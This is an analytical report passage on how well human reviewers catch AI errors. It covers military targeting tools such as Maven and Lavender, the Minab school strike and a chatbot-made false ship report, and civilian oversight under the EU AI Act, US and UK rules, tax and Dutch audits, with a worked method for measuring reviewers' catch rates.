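CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. Probasco studied the system's development in exercises by the army's 18th Airborne Corps. CSIS also cites the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

| Reported gain | Source | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many targets in a day | CSIS | The Iran war against an earlier maximum that CSIS does not give |
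| About 20 staff instead of more than 2,000 | Probasco | Exercises against a targeting team in the Iraq war |
| Five times the speed, on top of earlier gains | Unnamed official in Manson's book | Targeting with and without LLMs |

The second figure measures a saving in staff, although Kahn and colleagues describe it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. It also compares practice targets with those in a real war. None of the three figures measures how many targets were correct. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no error rate to support this.

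Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to check every target.

The pace of the strikes in Iran does not show how long reviews took. A thousand targets on the first day is one every 86 seconds, but planners could have reviewed many fixed sites weeks earlier. That day's pace was also exceptional. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

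### How review could weaken

A faster process leaves reviewers less time to open the underlying files. More targets mean more routine approvals, and a long run of correct approvals may make reviewers less alert to mistakes. Reviewers may also be further from the evidence. An officer who sees a building labelled "military facility" on a map may not know whether the label is based on last week's images or a ten-year-old database entry.

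Researchers have measured only parts of this problem. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 figures in which Maven was about 60% accurate, and less than 30% accurate in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old for AI, and they measure the tool's accuracy, not how often officers accept its errors. The West Point experiment did measure how often people accept errors, but the participants were cadets, the targets were imaginary, and the cadets had the image in front of them.

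Nobody appears to have published a test in which serving officers reviewed targets at different speeds, in different numbers, or with and without the original evidence. All three explanations are plausible, and research on civilian tools gives some support to the second, but how much each contributes in military targeting is unknown.

### Lavender and the accepted error rate

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. According to this account, officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that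 the person was male.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's later reporting for the *Washington Post*, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. Their footnote on this gives no figures for how long reviews took, so the dispute over the 20 seconds remains unresolved.

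The two accounts assign responsibility differently. Suppose a tool scores everyone in a city, and commanders allow attacks on people who score above 90. This might produce 500 targets, of whom 25 are not militants. Lowering the cut-off to 70 might produce 2,000 targets, of whom 300 are not militants. A commander who knows this and lowers the cut-off chooses to accept 275 more wrong targets to attack more militants.

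That choice is a policy, not over-reliance. Teaching reviewers about automation bias would do little to reduce the 300, because they would be applying the standard they had been given. Commanders would have to raise the cut-off or demand more evidence for each target. Whether the choice was lawful is a separate question, but because it was a policy, an investigator should start with the orders.

Both accounts could be partly right. Abraham's sources also said that the military began relying on Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding them about 90% accurate. If so, commanders knew that roughly one person in ten was wrongly marked. If they also gave reviewers only 20 seconds per person, the reviewers had little chance of catching those errors.

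### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released its report by mid-October. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way.

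Most of what is public about its findings therefore comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises their account. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. But commercial satellite images showed that the school had separate walls and entrances by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted buildings a year later.

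An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database. The *New York Times* reported that targeting staff used an image about seven years old in which the school did not appear. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018, unless the military's image was older than reported or less clear. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters finding cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

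Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI system Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

Palantir replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was responsible for the data, but said users can come to expect more of a system than its contract requires. After the strike became public, Palantir built tools to re-check the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies.

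If the officials are right, this was an omission error, in which staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. They may have been relying on a check that Maven did not perform. Whether this was over-reliance in the strict sense depends on what each reviewer could see. A reviewer with access to recent images could have noticed the school, but one who received only the database entry may not have been able to.

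In March, Semafor's sources instead blamed human error. They described the compound as a fixed target already on a list, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving ones. The two accounts are compatible, because people can create a false entry and others can trust software to catch it. But the March account makes it more likely that the site would have been attacked even without Maven.

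American forces have made similar mistakes without any reported role for AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites two strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other hit misidentified people in 2021 and killed ten civilians.

The evidence for AI's role varies from claim to claim:

| Claim | Evidence |
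|---|---|
| US forces used Maven during the campaign | Widely reported, and Central Command's commander has confirmed using AI to process data |
| The targeting database wrongly listed the school as a military site | Unnamed officials familiar with the investigation |
| Some staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg |
| Maven or an LLM proposed the school as a target | No published evidence |
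| AI decided on the attack without human approval | No published evidence, and the commander says people made the final decisions |

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This does not show that the school was among them. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. That finding concerns US conduct and does not establish what the software did.

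In their October 2026 letter to the White House, Raskin and Garcia cited the school as an example of AI misuse and also asked about the president's use of Grok. FedScoop quotes them as saying that the public has a right to know "if" the military killed children on a chatbot's faulty advice. Nothing published so far answers that question.

### The false report about a ship's cargo

The letter's other military example involves a chatbot more directly. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that a report that circulated in spring 2026 claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The ship was real, but the claim about its cargo was false.

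According to CNN's sources, cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other.

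Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board while aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it and called off the boarding.

This is better evidence of over-reliance than the school strike, because the AI produced the false claim and people acted on it. As with the police report in Birmingham, a familiar format hid the claim's source. But the account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to one news organisation, CNN, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people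 preparing the operation.

Somebody caught the error, which counts in favour of human review, but it is less clear whether a required check worked or an official happened to be curious. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before and the military had no common guidelines for catching them. More than 1.3 million defence personnel have used the Pentagon's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, so it is hard to estimate from a few known cases how often such errors occur.

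### Patriot and Vincennes

Military crews followed and rejected computer classifications long before LLMs existed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew, after the system classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system identified the jet as a ballistic missile.

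The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. The shootdowns are therefore a standard example of automation bias, but the crew who fired at the Tornado had few means of discovering that the classification they followed was wrong. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly also did not work.

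On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of harmful distrust, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected its output.

Judging by the US Navy's inquiry, the crew seem to have misread correct information rather than considered it and overruled it. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a military one. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack, and the inquiry suggested that stress had led them to distort the data unconsciously.

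An order to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. In both cases, the crew that fired needed a quick way to check a critical fact. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed a working friend-or-foe signal, and the crew that shot down the airliner needed a display that made a change in altitude obvious. The Aegis screens showed altitude as a number, so operators had to compare readings over time.

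### Records that would settle the open questions

Outsiders rarely know which strikes involved a targeting tool. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, the US military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Without a fuller list, researchers cannot compare civilian deaths in strikes with and without the tool. To judge how well reviewers catch errors, researchers would also need to know which proposed targets were rejected. If reviewers approved five wrong targets, they might have stopped 95 other wrong targets or none.

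The most useful record on the school would be the history of its entry in the targeting database, including when anyone last confirmed it. Maven's logs could show whether the site came from an old list or a new recommendation, and which images each reviewer opened. Training materials would show whether Central Command had told staff that Maven checked the age of intelligence. If it had, the case for over-reliance would be weaker, because staff were following bad instructions.

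Settling the dispute about Lavender would require the orders that set the cut-off, the results of the accuracy check and the time recorded for each approval. In the ship case, investigators would need the manifest, the analyst's prompts, the chatbot's answers and an account of why officials looked again.

Congress may obtain some of this through a House defence bill that would require the Pentagon to send its final report on Minab to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The deadline would not start while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was ongoing, and giving the report to the committee would not make it public.

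The military could also measure over-reliance without releasing wartime records. In an exercise, it could plant outdated entries among the practice targets, such as a former barracks that recent images show to be a clinic, and count how many of these the officers approve. Running the exercise at several speeds would show whether officers miss more errors when they have less time. The army already holds targeting exercises to develop Maven, and it could publish the error rates without revealing how the system finds targets.

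## Legal duties of human oversight and what audits find

The main rules on human oversight of government AI do not cover most of the targeting tools in the previous section. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the American rules exclude national security systems. Both require human oversight of civilian tools that can seriously affect people, and British guidance recommends it. But none of the three clearly requires an agency to measure whether overseers catch the tool's errors.

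### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many tools for assessing benefit and asylum claims. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system (automation bias), particularly when it gives recommendations.

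Before public bodies use such a system, they must assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights and describe how they will oversee it. They must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do the job. During use, they must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and, with some exceptions for law enforcement, tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case.

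Developers must test their systems, but the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how often overseers catch wrong outputs. A regulator could argue that oversight cannot be effective without such evidence. Awareness that a system can fail is a weak standard on its own, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator study knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong prompts.

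The Act also exempts some tools that only perform a preparatory task for a decision, unless they profile people. An agency might argue that an interview summariser fits this exemption, even though a summary can determine what an official knows about a case.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as migration and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline, apparently August 2030, for tools that public authorities already use.

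### The American memorandum

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including fraud detection in benefits and risk assessments in immigration cases.

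Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, data quality and possible effects on the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train and assess the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

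An agency could meet the requirement to assess operators by checking whether they catch errors, but it could also meet it with a quiz at the end of a training course. The memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was more specific. It required training, assessment and oversight to help operators combat problems "such as automation bias". It also required agencies, where law and policy allowed, to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. M-25-21 contains neither requirement, so someone might have a right to appeal without knowing that a tool was involved.

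Agencies can also avoid the strictest requirements by deciding that a tool is not a principal basis for their decisions. If M-25-21 presumes the use to be high-impact, they must document that determination and publish a summary of it where the law allows. But whether a tool's score or summary is a principal basis depends on how much staff rely on it. An agency that has never measured that reliance may sincerely believe that its officials decide mainly from the case file.

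Under M-25-21, each agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The memo creates no rights for the public, so people who suspect that an official accepted an AI tool's output in their case without scrutiny would need to rely on other laws.

### British guidance and transparency records

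Britain has no equivalent AI law. The Government Digital Service's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, test tools fully before deployment and check them regularly in use. It is guidance and sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

Government policy also requires central departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. On the standard form, departments describe how staff use the output, what training they receive, how people review decisions and how someone can appeal. A department can complete the form accurately without having tested its reviewers. Publication has been slow. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records as of January 2025.

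AlgorithmWatch found the British, German and Swiss registers useful for learning which tools exist, but said they give only limited information about how those tools influence decisions.

### Green's objection

Ben Green's 2022 journal paper on human oversight, cited earlier in its 2021 version, reviews 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, which they often can't. An agency can then justify a faulty tool by pointing to the official who reviews it. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the leaders who chose the tool or the company that built it.

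Green proposes that an agency must justify a tool before adopting it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval.

There is a good case for human review even when reviewers miss many errors. An official may have information that the tool lacks. A person who appeals needs someone with the authority to consider new evidence and change the decision. Human review can also make it easier to hold someone responsible. In the ruling on the humanities grants, for example, the judge refused to let officials shift responsibility to ChatGPT.

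The evidence that people correct AI errors is mixed. Participants who checked company emissions missed most of the errors that broke a definition, and most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges made worse choices when they overrode the algorithm. These findings support Green's argument. But hotline staff in Allegheny County noticed many children whose displayed risk scores were too low, and officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it.

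Appeals have an advantage over routine checks because the person affected has a strong reason to look for mistakes and often knows the facts. For example, immigration judges in New York granted bond to some people ICE had detained without bond. But appeals cannot replace checks before a decision, because a claimant cannot challenge an undisclosed summary and an appeal may come after weeks in detention.

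Green is right that an agency should have to prove that its reviewers catch errors, but his proposal could delay helpful tools. In the Colorado trial, children whose social workers could see a risk score had fewer injuries, though the evidence was only suggestive. A fair standard would compare officials using the tool with officials working without it, because decisions made without AI can also be poor. An agency could collect this evidence in a limited trial before wider use.

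### An audit of five tax tools

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the US tax agency (the IRS), published a report in September 2026 on five high-impact AI tools that help the agency choose which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21.

Only one of the five tools had records of data-quality testing. Staff told the auditors that they had checked the data for all five, and the missing records do not prove otherwise. But a later team cannot repeat or question an unrecorded check. Managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made it a priority (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

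The five tools draw on a data warehouse whose internal web page advises staff not to use it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. Errors in the warehouse could affect whom the IRS investigates. An examiner without access to the source record may be unable to correct such an error, however carefully they review the output.

M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the tools. The IRS promised to finish its impact assessments by November 2026, about seven months after that deadline. Neither ExecutiveGov nor Bracken mentions a suspension or a waiver. IRS managers said in July that the Treasury had still not given them guidance on implementing the memorandum. The IRS says it introduced standard data-quality procedures that month, and its AI governance policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses.

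The findings concern documents and data, so they do not show how examiners respond when a tool selects a taxpayer. An examiner might treat the selection as a sign of wrongdoing, as officials may have done with flagged benefit claims in the Netherlands, or might examine the return with an open mind. Even if all five tools were fully documented, examiners could still miss mistakes.

Another audit by the same inspector came closer to measuring results. According to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the audit found that a high percentage of examinations chosen by IRS selection models ended with no change to the tax owed, and that the agency could use examination results to improve the models. This is evidence about how well the models choose cases, but it doesn't show whether staff could have spotted the poor choices beforehand. It also leaves out returns that the models wrongly passed over, because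 nobody examined them.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms against basic requirements for governance, data, privacy, security and ethics. Three met all the requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including bias, data leaks and poor control over the algorithm's performance. The police, for example, had not checked a crime prediction system for bias.

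This audit examined more than paperwork, and its findings could lead to better tools. But its headline results cover the algorithms and the controls around them, not the share of wrong outputs that officials noticed, so a tool could pass even if its users accepted every error it made.

### Missing prompts

When officials use a chatbot, an auditor needs a record of the prompt and the answer. Without them, the auditor cannot tell whether the chatbot made a mistake, the official asked a slanted question, or someone changed the answer later. AlgorithmWatch gives an example from April 2025, when observers found that the formula behind President Trump's tariffs matched one that several chatbots suggested, though it accepts that it cannot prove the link.

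Freedom-of-information requests have produced little beyond the seven Peter Kyle prompts mentioned earlier, in which he asked, among other things, which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The British government rejected wider requests as "vexatious", a legal ground for refusing unreasonable or overly burdensome requests. By comparison, officials were sending about 30,000 messages a week to Redbox, the government's own chatbot, in the summer of 2025.

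AlgorithmWatch also asked for chatbot prompts that the German chancellor and two ministers had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry gave the denial described earlier, although its minister has said that he or she uses chatbots, and the research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister. The chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published its findings. A minister can therefore use a chatbot to think through policy without creating anything the ministry treats as an official record.

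Public inventories of AI uses also have gaps. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. Of these, 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt research projects, so the public could learn about fewer than half.

*AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make American agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration cuts regulation. Agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones, and courts can overturn a rule that lacks adequate reasons. If an LLM sorted 50,000 comments into themes and left out a serious objection, officials might never answer it, and the published explanation would not show why.

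Publishing every prompt would expose some personal or secret information, and officials may stop testing ideas if every rough question becomes public. Agencies can avoid this by keeping records without publishing all of them. When AI output contributes to a decision, the agency should store the prompt, the output, the model version and the source documents with the case file for at least as long as someone can appeal. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, and those logs may not contain the full prompt.

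### Checking whether reviewers catch errors

Before an agency tests whether its oversight works, it should decide how many of its AI tool's errors it is willing to let through. Suppose it handles 10,000 benefit claims a year with a tool that summarises each claim and recommends approval or refusal. If the tool is wrong in 4% of cases, it makes 400 errors a year. If the agency will tolerate staff accepting errors in 1% of all decisions, or 100 a year, officials must catch at least 300 of the 400 errors, or 75%.

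The first check is to plant errors in closed cases, as described earlier. The agency mixes 200 closed cases into ordinary work over the year. In 100 of them, the recommendation is wrong because the summary contains a false statement or omits an important fact. The other 100 contain no errors and are used to test whether officials reject good advice. If officials catch 80 of the 100 errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 70% and 90%.

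Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so the agency also needs a blind review of live cases, like the one described earlier, with a third official to settle disagreements. If officials overrode 300 recommendations that year and accepted 9,700, the reviewers could recheck all 300 overrides and a random 600 of the accepted recommendations. At half an hour each, this would take 450 hours.

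The agency can then compare overrides with the correct decisions. Suppose the reviewers find that 200 of the 300 overrides were right, and that 12 of the 600 accepted recommendations (2%) were wrong. Applied to the whole year, this gives:

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official accepted the recommendation | 9,506 | 194 |
| Official overrode it | 100 | 200 |

The tool was wrong 394 times, and officials caught 200 of those errors, or 51%. They also rejected 100 correct recommendations, so their overrides produced a net gain of only 100 correct decisions. Because the 2% comes from a sample, the true catch rate could be between about 37% and 66%, which is still below the 75% target.

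The planted errors had suggested a catch rate of 80%, so they were probably too easy to spot. The agency should base the next set on the real errors that the reviewers found. It should also look at which kinds of errors officials missed. Officials may need more time with the original documents if they mostly missed omissions, or training if they mostly missed errors of law.

The agency should not penalize individual officials for their results, because they may then put more effort into spotting test cases than into checking real ones. If the catch rate is below the target, the agency should stop using the tool for the affected type of claim until a new test shows the problem is fixed. It should also repeat the test after any significant change to the model or prompt and publish the catch rate in the tool's transparency record.
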